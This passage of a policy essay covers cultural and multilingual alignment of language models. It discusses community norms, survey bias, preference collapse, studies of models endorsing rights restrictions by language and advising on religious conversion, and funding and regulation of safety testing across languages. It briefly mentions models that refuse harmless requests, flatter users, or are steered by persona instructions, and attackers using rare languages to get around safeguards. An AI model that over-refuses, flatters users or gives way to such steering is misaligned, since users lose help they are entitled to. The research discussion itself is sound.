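Some judgements can't be divided in this way. A person may hint at suicidal thoughts with an idiom that sounds harmless in translation, and a clinician who reads only the English will miss it. Projects should save the few people who have clinical training and know the patient's language for these cases. These people could list the expressions that patients use for dangerous symptoms, then check a sample of answers in which a misunderstanding could do serious harm. The African experts whose questions Abdullahi and colleagues used would be an obvious group to ask.

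### Do professional norms serve the public?

Professional norms can also protect the people who write them. Referring every legal question to a lawyer is cautious, but it also creates work for lawyers. If only lawyers judge a chatbot's answers, they may not notice how often someone who has a simple question and can't afford a lawyer gets no help.

In the data from Lyu and colleagues, individual doctors agreed with the original users' choices 60% to 64% of the time. The share of unanimous verdicts implies that two doctors agreed with each other about 70% of the time, so the gap between doctors and users is fairly small. Some of that gap is desirable, since most users can't tell whether a confident answer about a drug is wrong. The study doesn't show how much of the rest comes from doctors being more cautious than patients need.

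In medicine, patients' outcomes after treatment offer a standard outside the profession. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train and test medical models on real patients' outcomes, because expert opinions and guidelines can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. Outcomes could also expose a norm that suits doctors more than patients. But outcome data takes years to collect, and health systems that serve small language communities may have little of it. Legal advice rarely has such a clear measure of success.

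Developers can at least record professionals' judgements separately from those of patients or clients. Professionals can judge whether an answer is correct and safe, while patients or clients judge whether they understood it and could act on it. When lawyers prefer a referral and clients prefer a direct answer, the lawyers should have to name the harm that the referral would prevent.

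## Who speaks for a community, and when should its norms give way?

A developer who wants a model to follow a community's norms has to choose whom to ask and how to combine answers that conflict. Choosing whom to ask can be difficult because some communities, such as cultures, have no membership list like a hospital's list of doctors. Both choices can leave people out. A norm that most members share may still harm some of them, so the developer also has to decide when the model shouldn't follow it.

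### How recruitment can turn a minority into a majority

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 37 AI projects found their participants. Researchers usually recruited people themselves, mostly through organisations, social media, websites, advertisements and formal events. Many projects didn't record the details of their recruitment, so readers can't tell who never heard about the projects. Some left out people who were hard to involve, such as the patients affected by a tool for healthcare workers.

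For example, suppose 30% of a community lives in a city, and city people are three times as likely as the rest to see and answer an online survey. City people will then make up 56% of respondents. If 80% of city people and 30% of everyone else approve of a norm, it has 45% support in the community but 58% in the survey. The norm would pass a 50% cut-off like the one in the Sri Lankan survey, although most of the community does not approve of it.

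Asking community leaders instead has its own bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that leaders may exaggerate how far their group agrees, because a united front strengthens their case with outsiders. Leaders are most likely to leave out religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children, whom philosophers call "minorities within minorities". Simulated respondents are no substitute, since they matched small ethnic groups poorly too.

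### A community split 60 to 40

Suppose the developer knows from a perfect sample that 60% of a community thinks adults should get their parents' blessing before taking a job abroad, while 40% thinks they should decide alone. A thousand members, split in the same proportions, ask a chatbot for advice.

| What the model does | Users whose advice fits their own norm |
|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 600 (all of the majority, none of the minority) |
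| Gives each answer as often as people hold it | 520 (360 of the majority, 160 of the minority) |
| Asks each user first, and everyone replies | 1,000 |
| Asks first, but a fifth don't reply and get the majority's answer | 920 |

Ordinary preference training tends towards the first row, even if the dataset keeps every vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% majority corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and DPO training reaches its optimum, the probability of the majority's answer is

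$$P(\text{majority}) = \frac{1.5^{1/\beta}}{1 + 1.5^{1/\beta}}$$

This is 60% with β at 1 and 98% with β at 0.1, a common setting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this effect preference collapse.

In the example, matching the distribution of opinion serves fewer people than using the majority label, even though it sounds fairer. Each user gets only one answer, and many get the wrong one by chance. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a similar objection, that no single user experiences the spread of answers across all users. The model could instead explain both norms in one reply and mention that opinion is divided. This would include everyone's view but give users less direct advice.

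Asking the user works best here because the advice is personal, but it assumes that people know what they want. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that one person can hold several strong priorities that conflict, and that forcing a choice then distorts the record of their preferences. Their mathematical model suggests that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce how many questions are needed to learn their preferences. A chatbot that asks about parents and jobs abroad should therefore accept "I'm torn" as an answer.

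Asking each user what they prefer doesn't settle a decision that binds everyone. Suppose a forum is choosing between a strict rule on insults and a lenient one. Sixty members rate the strict rule 5 and the lenient one 3, while the other forty rate them 1 and 3. Adding up the ratings favours the strict rule by 340 to 300. But if the forum wants to avoid a rule that anyone strongly dislikes, it should choose the lenient one, because nobody rates it below 3. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes the general point that ratings alone do not determine a joint decision. Someone also has to choose how to combine them, and a community should make that choice itself, preferably before it sees which side would win.

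### Disagreement in Nepali comments

Even people from the same community may disagree about what one of its members is saying. For *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) collected 2,148 YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal to work abroad. Three native speakers independently labelled 300 of them for the writer's stance on migration, main motive, values and emotion. They could also mark a comment as expressing no view on migration.

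The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.55. They agreed fairly well on whether a comment expressed a view (0.64), but for comments that did, agreement on which view fell to 0.42. Nyachhyon and colleagues interpret this as real plurality, because one person may hear anger at the state where another hears despair. That is plausible, but overlapping categories could also lower agreement. The annotators were also interpreting other people's opinions, not giving their own, so the scores don't measure how divided Nepalis are about migration.

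When three leading models had to assign a view to every comment, they agreed with one another more than the native speakers did (0.72), but they also assigned views to the 116 comments that the annotators judged to express none. A developer who used agreement between models as a quality check would have accepted those labels. Once the models could abstain, they matched or beat an individual native speaker on comments where the other two annotators agreed. However, all three still labelled one writer as in favour of migration when the writer had asked only how much a person can really save abroad.

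Nyachhyon and colleagues also asked models to answer questions as six kinds of Nepali people, such as someone who opposes migration out of patriotism. Native speakers judged that the models got each of the four traits right 59% to 77% of the time, but all four together only 33% of the time. So even if a model asks users about their values, its answers may not reflect all of them.

### The case against cultural alignment

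Everything so far assumes that a community has norms a developer can collect. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, think this misunderstands culture. People enact culture in their daily dealings with one another, relying on intuitions they often can't put into words. A dataset records traces of this behaviour without the relationships that gave it meaning.

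The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the example of a twitch and a wink. Both are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message, and an observer has to know the people and the situation to tell which it is. Similarly, a blunt reply may be rude to an uncle and affectionate to a friend. A label such as "Nepalis value politeness" doesn't help a model tell these cases apart.

Nationality, race and religion are therefore poor substitutes for culture. More data about each category wouldn't solve the problem, because culture varies at every scale. It can differ between regions of a country and between villages in a region, and two families in one village may handle the same dispute differently. Orlowski and colleagues add that when developers collect "cultural data" without defining their goal, "culturally aligned" comes to mean whatever the model happens to learn. The developers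 then test the model on benchmarks that someone else built on equally unclear assumptions.

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) notes that the SeaExam benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and that LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture", which ignores Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

The criticism of national labels has some experimental support. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about situations where a local custom conflicts with what someone wants to do. In one example, a guest in India would rather start eating while the food is hot than wait for the host. Participants agreed with one another least when the situation was set in their own country. This may be because they knew how flexible the custom was, or because people rely on the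 same stereotypes about foreign countries. Either way, asking outsiders would make a custom look more settled than asking insiders would.

Models also seem to give people more or less freedom depending on the country. The models Borah and colleagues tested were more likely to favour personal preferences in Western and Latin American settings, and custom in most of Asia and the Middle East. The models often chose the same option as most people, but they were poor at identifying which situations divided people, with a best correlation of only 0.24.

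Orlowski and colleagues think developers should keep trying, and they set three conditions for success: the model represents a specific cultural context, it can produce answers with layered meaning, and each answer responds to the context and intentions in the user's prompt. A model can therefore be culturally aligned only in particular conversations. Instead of relying on a single accuracy score, they would have ethnographers study those conversations, with feedback from the people involved. They haven't tested this approach, and it would be slow and expensive to repeat for thousands of communities.

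### Why some expectations have to be shared

As *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe others think they ought to. For example, a person who dislikes queues still needs to know that the others in the shop expect one. If culture differed completely from one conversation to the next, nobody could be rude to a stranger, because there would be no shared expectation to violate.

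*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that a norm has force because many people classify behaviour in much the same way, so one person can't change it alone. A model that learned only each user's preferences would miss these shared expectations. It might tell a visitor who is more comfortable in shoes to keep them on, which would offend the host.

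This reply justifies a shared target for a particular setting, such as visits to a home or posts on a forum, but not for a whole nation. That is close to the limited context the critics ask for. It also suggests that a model should present a norm as a fact about what people expect, such as "Most families here would expect you to ask your parents." Someone from the 40% can use that information and still reject the norm, whereas "You should ask your parents" imposes the majority's norm on them. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which describes a system that generates cultural norms to guide a model's advice, likewise recommends presenting them as expectations with limited scope instead of obligations.

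### When models accept limits on human rights

Some expectations conflict with a person's rights. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how models judge government restrictions on rights. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios based on 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios covered a minor and a severe restriction of each article, each set in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. The team used Google Translate to put them into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, for a total of 1,152 scenarios including the originals.

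Eleven models wrote a paragraph on whether each action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores varied most across languages, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Scores in Zulu depended heavily on the model, ranging from 1.74 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5.

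A second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, gave similar results. The table shows the average scores for five of the models and for all eleven.

| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 3.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
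| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| All eleven | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

All eleven models scored higher in Chinese than in English. They also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. Instructions had a larger effect than language. When the team told Gemma 3 27B to act as a staunch defender of government authority, its score rose from 2.27 to almost 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4 under the same instruction but was easier to steer in other languages than in English.

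A high score can be reasonable. For example, one minor restriction on freedom from slavery is three months of compulsory community service with a small payment, housing and meals, which many people would accept. Four computer science students rated 20 of the English scenarios, and their averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. For most models, the gap between languages was smaller than that. Nobody asked Hindi or Chinese speakers, so the results can't show whether the models reflect local opinion. But the scenarios don't specify a location, so a model that accepts more restrictions because a user writes in Hindi is guessing the user's politics from their language.

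The study covers only restrictions imposed by governments, not those that a family or religious community places on its own members, which are harder to judge. The models in the study all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Three positions on limits

One position sets universal limits and allows local variation within them. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to put a non-negotiable minimum first, and they accept that it would rule out many preferences people really have. The philosopher Will Kymlicka offers a way to set these limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends "external protections", which shield a minority from the power of the wider society, but rejects "internal restrictions", which a group places on its own members. Critics reply that the two can be hard to separate, for example when a self-governing Native community has membership rules that discriminate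 against women.

Someone also has to set the limits on a community's norms, and a company in California may mistake its own customs for universal rights. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting what each limit forbids, who set it, and whether it silences some populations more than others.

A second position is to defer to the community. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a moderation filter for Arabic models that is meant to favour answers that fit norms "widely" recognised in Arab societies. It deliberately leaves out differences between those societies. Deference has appeal for people whose languages and customs outsiders have suppressed, but critics of deference worry about community members with little power. Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, points to a tension between equality for women and the preservation of disadvantaged cultures.

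Many philosophers think the state should not interfere with groups as long as their members are free to leave. Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, describes this as the dominant view in the field at the time. On this view, if people could leave but choose to stay, the state should assume that they value membership more than an end to harsh treatment.

The third position is to defer to the individual user. *NORMCRAFT* recommends letting users explain their circumstances, challenge a norm and refuse advice based on it. This protects the 40% in the earlier example, and the model doesn't have to know who speaks for the community. But a user may be acting under pressure or want help to control somebody else. Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset so that models could learn more varied values, but they don't recommend steering models towards every preference people express.

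### A teenager who wants to leave the family's religion

Models already give uneven advice about religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user who had belonged to one religion all their life told 20 models that they felt drawn to another. The 14 options, including atheism and agnosticism, gave 182 combinations. A model judge rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), and its ratings closely matched those of six people on a sample of 28.

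Every model treated some religions differently. Claude models tended to discourage people from changing religion, while the rest tended to encourage it. Nearly all discouraged people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave. Llama 4 Maverick suggested prayer and scripture to a Catholic drawn to agnosticism. Some differences may have good reasons, since certain religions rarely accept converts or severely penalize people who leave. The prompts were in English and gave no age or family background, so they leave out the circumstances that make changing religion dangerous for some people.

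Suppose a 16-year-old who lives with her parents tells a language model, in her family's language, that she no longer believes in their religion and asks whether she can leave it.

Under universal limits, the model would start from Article 18 of the Universal Declaration, which includes the freedom to change one's religion. It would answer her honestly without trying to push her back. Local knowledge would help it explain how relatives might react and who could be safe to talk to. Her age complicates this, because international law also recognises parents' role in guiding their children's religious upbringing, but that role doesn't require a chatbot to hide her options.

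A model that deferred to the community would probably urge her to stay, particularly if religious leaders had written its rules. Members' freedom to leave doesn't justify deferring to the community here, because she depends on her parents for food and a home, and a chatbot may be the only place where she can ask. Having the model discourage her would also weaken that freedom.

A model that defers to her as an individual would respect her doubts, but agreeing with whatever she says could also hurt her. If it praised her courage and encouraged her to tell her parents tonight, she could lose her home. The model should ask whether she is safe and what she wants to happen, and let her decide what she believes.

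Suppose her father asks the same model how to read her private messages and stop her from seeing friends outside the religion. Deferring to the user would mean helping him, and deferring to the community might too. Only universal limits give the model a reason to refuse that help while still advising him on how to talk to his daughter. Universal limits handle both cases best, provided they are few and leave everything else to the user. Under Kymlicka's distinction, the community can fairly demand that the model not disparage its religion or treat it worse than others, but not that the model keep its members from leaving.

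The people with the most at stake should help write the rules for such conversations. Some feminist and democratic theorists would give women's views special weight when a disputed practice concerns them, and the same reasoning applies to young people who have left a religion, or thought about leaving and stayed. These young people are too few to win a vote and unlikely to answer a survey that their parents or leaders might see, so a developer would have to find them through people they trust and keep their names secret.

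## Who should pay for language coverage, and who should check it?

Making a model safe in a new language costs much the same whether the language has 100,000 speakers or 100 million, because someone still has to write prompts, find native speakers and pay them to read the answers. The income from adding the language depends on how many speakers will pay for the model and how much they can afford. A developer that adds languages in order of profit will therefore start with those of rich or very large countries, and stop long before it reaches languages such as Santali.

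### Why the market leaves small languages out

Small languages also cost more to serve. Models split text in some languages into far more pieces, called tokens, than the same content in English. An opinion article published by CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, describes this "token tax", which makes answers slower and more expensive. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of using AI in such languages at up to five times the cost in English.

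A simple formula shows how the two costs combine. A developer's yearly profit from a language is

$$\text{profit} = N (r - k c) - F$$

where N is the number of paying users, r the revenue from each, c the computing cost of serving an English speaker, k the extra cost factor for the language, and F the fixed cost of covering it. In a made-up example, F is $500,000, r is $20 and c is $4. With k at 1, the developer breaks even at 31,250 users. With k at 3, it needs 62,500. With k at 5, it never breaks even, because each user costs as much as they pay. Businesses that buy access by the token pay the extra cost themselves, so in their case the developer loses customers instead of margin.

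The market does work for large languages. Anthropic spent six months collecting better training data in ten of India's most widely spoken languages, including Hindi and Urdu, and reports that its models improved. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India was by then Anthropic's second-largest market. But the ten languages include none of the four that Ghosal and colleagues tested (Odia, Bodo, Santali and Manipuri), although Odia has over 30 million speakers.

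Checking a model is much cheaper than building one. If three native speakers each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 answers, the work would take 150 hours and cost $3,600 at $24 an hour, the rate that physicians in the *ClinAlign* project received. Writing the prompts and finding the readers would add to the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with the $200 billion in investment that India's government expects over the next two years. A company therefore has a poor excuse if it cites cost for not testing a language it already sells in. The harder problem is that no single company gains much by paying for the tests.

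### What developers promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, at a global AI summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian companies or projects Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. That list does not include any Chinese developer or xAI, whose Grok models differed more between languages than most models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

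The signatories promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use AI. They also promised to work with governments and local organisations on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts", as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports. Companies can still choose the tools and methods.

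This is a promise to help build tests. As reported, it doesn't specify any languages, set a pass mark or require anyone to publish results. The only deadline The Asia Group gives, the next summit, is for the usage figures. The stated aim, that AI should work effectively across languages, is also broader than safety. A company could keep the promise by helping to build a good test of farming advice in Telugu, without ever measuring how often its model gives Telugu speakers dangerous answers.

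The commitments are voluntary. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the evaluation requirement "clear, albeit nonbinding" and a massive step forward, but fear it could become a box-checking exercise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign to have any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

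The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework. That framework is also voluntary, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) announced in March that a new version was coming. In *Building Momentum*, Partnership on AI promises to track what companies and governments do about their summit commitments before the next meeting, in Geneva in 2027. There is little public sign yet that the pledge has led any signatory to produce safety results by language. Anthropic is working with Indian non-profits to build tests of Indian-language performance in agriculture and law, but it announced that work shortly before the commitments, so the work can't be attributed to them.

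### Three tiers of coverage

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum cited the New Delhi commitments in its brief on multilingual testing and suggested how developers might divide their effort. The proposal has three tiers:

- **Full capability** for high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
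- **Basic capability** for additional languages.
- **A minimum safety floor** for low-resource languages, along with some targeted research.

The tiers cover only tests for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum doesn't define the floor in numbers. It wants broader language coverage for attempts to get around safeguards, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

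That is sensible for preventing catastrophes, such as someone using Zulu to get weapons instructions, but it isn't designed to protect Zulu speakers from bad medical advice. A language could meet the floor while its speakers had no protection against local insults or against a model that misunderstands a question about a sick child. Treating available resources as a reason to prioritise a language also favours languages that already have them.

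It would be hard to test whether a model meets even the minimum standard. A reviewer has to be fluent in the language and know enough chemistry or computer security to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. The prompts themselves can be dangerous, and export controls may restrict who is allowed to read them. A small language may have only a few qualified reviewers, some of them in countries where they can't legally see the test.

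Industry tests for other harms also begin with widely spoken languages. The Forum cites AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese. MLCommons, an industry consortium, plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

### What public bodies test and fund

If companies won't pay for languages that bring in little money, governments could. Mustafa and Wu found that tests written by native speakers exist mostly where an institution has invested in them, as with Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali. There are almost none for the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, or for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review, only 7 focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of 10 benchmarks for general ability. Researchers evidently can collect data in these languages, but they have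 collected much less for safety.

Government safety institutes have done the most visible public testing, including the joint exercise in ten languages that showed model judges to be unreliable. The institutes earlier gave attention to subjects such as bias, but they now concentrate more on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singh and colleagues describe how Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and how the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. With these priorities, an institute with a fixed number of staff will find it harder to make time to test for stereotypes in languages such as Hausa.

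Two international reports have drawn attention to multilingual safety, but neither comes with money for testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments, identifies multilingual safety as an underdeveloped area of research. The Forum adds that the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities by scientists from many countries, includes it as a shared priority.

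The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) supports local language projects through its Local Language Accelerators in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, according to Song and colleagues, who work for UNDP and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Language communities and other local partners decide who owns the data and how to share any revenue, so the projects provide some of the data sovereignty that Māori campaigners ask for. A separate UNDP lab supports 17 organisations and teams that work on online safety. One of them, Migrasia, has linked unreliable translation tools to more frequent exploitation of migrant workers. Song and colleagues give no budgets or safety results for these projects, so it's too early to tell how much protection they have provided.

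They also explain that money for safety tests alone may not be enough, because most low-resource languages still can't be tested systematically. Models don't understand these languages well enough for a test to mean much. They propose that a model should first recognise the script and understand the text, then follow instructions and reason about context, and only later undergo full safety checks.

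The New Delhi summit produced several plans for sharing the cost. A working group proposed a common repository of tests for countries of the Global South. Fifteen research institutions launched a network for trustworthy AI, and the UN secretary-general called for a global AI fund of $3 billion. Singh and colleagues suggest a shared scientific body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit models for countries and start-ups that can't afford their own audits. They think there is little support for a global watchdog, and the United States used the summit to reject global governance of AI. A body that only ran tests and published the results might meet less resistance, because it would need no power over anyone.

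### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a developer to test a model in any particular language.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it doesn't specify in which languages. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the Act will require training and test data to reflect the geographical and social setting where people will use the system. A regulator could argue that this covers the local language. The Act is more explicit about paperwork, requiring companies to translate their declaration that a high-risk system meets the rules into a language that national authorities can easily understand.

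California's law requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a list of the languages the model supports. The developer doesn't have to show that the model is safe in those languages or explain what "supports" means.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is a better precedent. It requires the largest platforms to report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. So reporting by language is practical, at least for companies of that size. However, the duty covers only the 24 official languages, so platforms can leave out Catalan, which has millions of speakers.

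### Models built at home

Many governments would rather build a model than wait for a foreign company to improve one. SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asia, is part of a national programme with a budget of S$70 million. The initiative behind Switzerland's Apertus began with a grant of 20 million francs and more than 10 million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer. Its developers trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, with around 40% of the data not in English, and published the data and methods as well as the model. In India, Sarvam AI has released a 105-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages, according to The Asia Group. India's constitution also lists 22 languages, including Odia, Bodo, Santali and Manipuri. If Sarvam's model covers the same ones, it serves speakers whom Anthropic's ten-language effort left out.

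Local models can therefore extend coverage, but they aren't automatically safer. SEA-LION gave unsafe answers to about half of Lim and colleagues' Singlish prompts before they trained it further, and each Korean model that Lee and colleagues tested was either more permissive or more cautious than most. A team that has spent its budget on pretraining may have little left for safety, whereas big American companies can spread the cost of safety over hundreds of millions of users.

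Singapore's government also tried a much cheaper approach, a filter called LionGuard 2. It needed only about 26,000 examples, most of them local comments, which proved far more useful than public English data. A filter can't improve a model's Tamil or teach it what to say, but it can work with any model, including future ones. A government with a small budget would probably protect more people by paying for a local test and a local filter first. It might still build a whole model for other reasons, such as independence from suppliers who might withdraw access. Open training data, like that of Apertus, also lets outsiders check which languages a model was trained on.

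### When local moderation becomes censorship

A government that pays for a filter may also want to decide what it blocks. China's rules on generative AI, for example, require its output to uphold "core socialist values", alongside more familiar bans on violence and discrimination. A classifier that detects ethnic insults in a local language can also be trained to detect criticism of the president. Speakers of small languages now have some accidental protection because censors can't read everything, and cheap moderation in those languages could remove it.

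People sometimes support this worry by claiming that at least 22 countries mandate automated moderation. The figure comes from *Freedom on the Net 2023*, a survey of 70 countries by the American organisation Freedom House. But Freedom House counted laws that either require or *encourage* platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech that the authorities dislike, so the number of countries with a strict mandate is smaller. The survey is also about social media and predates most rules on chatbots.

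India's 2021 rules for large platforms show how hard it is to separate moderation that protects people from censorship. The rules require platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools against depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, a use few people would oppose. The same duty covers exact copies of material that a platform has already removed under an official order. If that order targeted a legitimate protest, software will remove every copy without anyone reviewing it again.

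Small languages still need moderation, because without it their speakers would keep receiving threats and abuse. It would be safer to publish the filter's categories and error rates, and to have people outside the government choose the test examples. Those examples should include harmless political speech, such as jokes about ministers and calls for a strike, so that blocking it counts toward the filter's error rate. Publication won't restrain a government that wants to censor openly, but it makes political censorship harder to pass off as child protection.

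### A duty that someone could check

The New Delhi pledge is hard to enforce partly because nobody could prove that a company had broken it. A better rule would set requirements that an outsider can check by counting, such as how many of a test's prompts were written by native speakers. Under a looser standard, a company and a regulator would argue over whether a test was "culturally grounded". When a second person scored some of the benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review for qualities like this, on a scale from 0 to 2, the two scorers gave the same score only 51% of the time.

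The simplest version would build on California's list of supported languages. For each language, the developer would publish a row like those below, which use made-up figures.

| Language | Prompts (native-authored) | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1,000 (600) | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Yoruba | 300 (150) | 9% | 8% | 14% |
| Santali | 0 | not tested | not tested | – |

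The last row matters most, because it lets a clinic know not to rely on the model in Santali and a funder know where to spend money. An average over all three languages would hide that gap. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends reporting results separately by language and type of harm, along with how much reviewers disagreed. It advises developers to check model judges in each language before relying on them, and to test the model alone as well as the finished product, since a filter around the model may work only in English.

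The number of prompts has to be in the table because a clean result on a short test proves little. If a model gives no unsafe answers to n representative prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. After 300 prompts the rate could be 1%, and after 30 it could be 10%.

Native speakers should review the answers, and the developer shouldn't be the only one who chooses the reviewers. According to Bhatia and colleagues, companies often select which researchers get access to their models. They want companies to protect good-faith testers from legal threats and to publish detailed results, even without acting on every finding. They also recommend involving people who know how a tool will be used. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers on a test called Samiksha, and learned which medical terms patients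 use and how long they like answers to be.

Developers should pay for this testing in every language they list as supported, since they profit from offering that language. Public money should go to languages that no company would list, where the work has to begin with basic data. Governments can start without a new law. CEPA's article suggests using public procurement. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy any chatbot that lacks test results for each language its patients speak.

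A strict duty could backfire if companies respond by dropping small languages from the list or making their models refuse to answer in them. Speakers would lose a tool that is useful even if it may be flawed. To avoid that, the rule should let a developer keep serving an untested language as long as it tells users, in that language, that it hasn't tested the model in it. Once enough people use the model in that language, say 100,000 a month, the developer would have to run the test.
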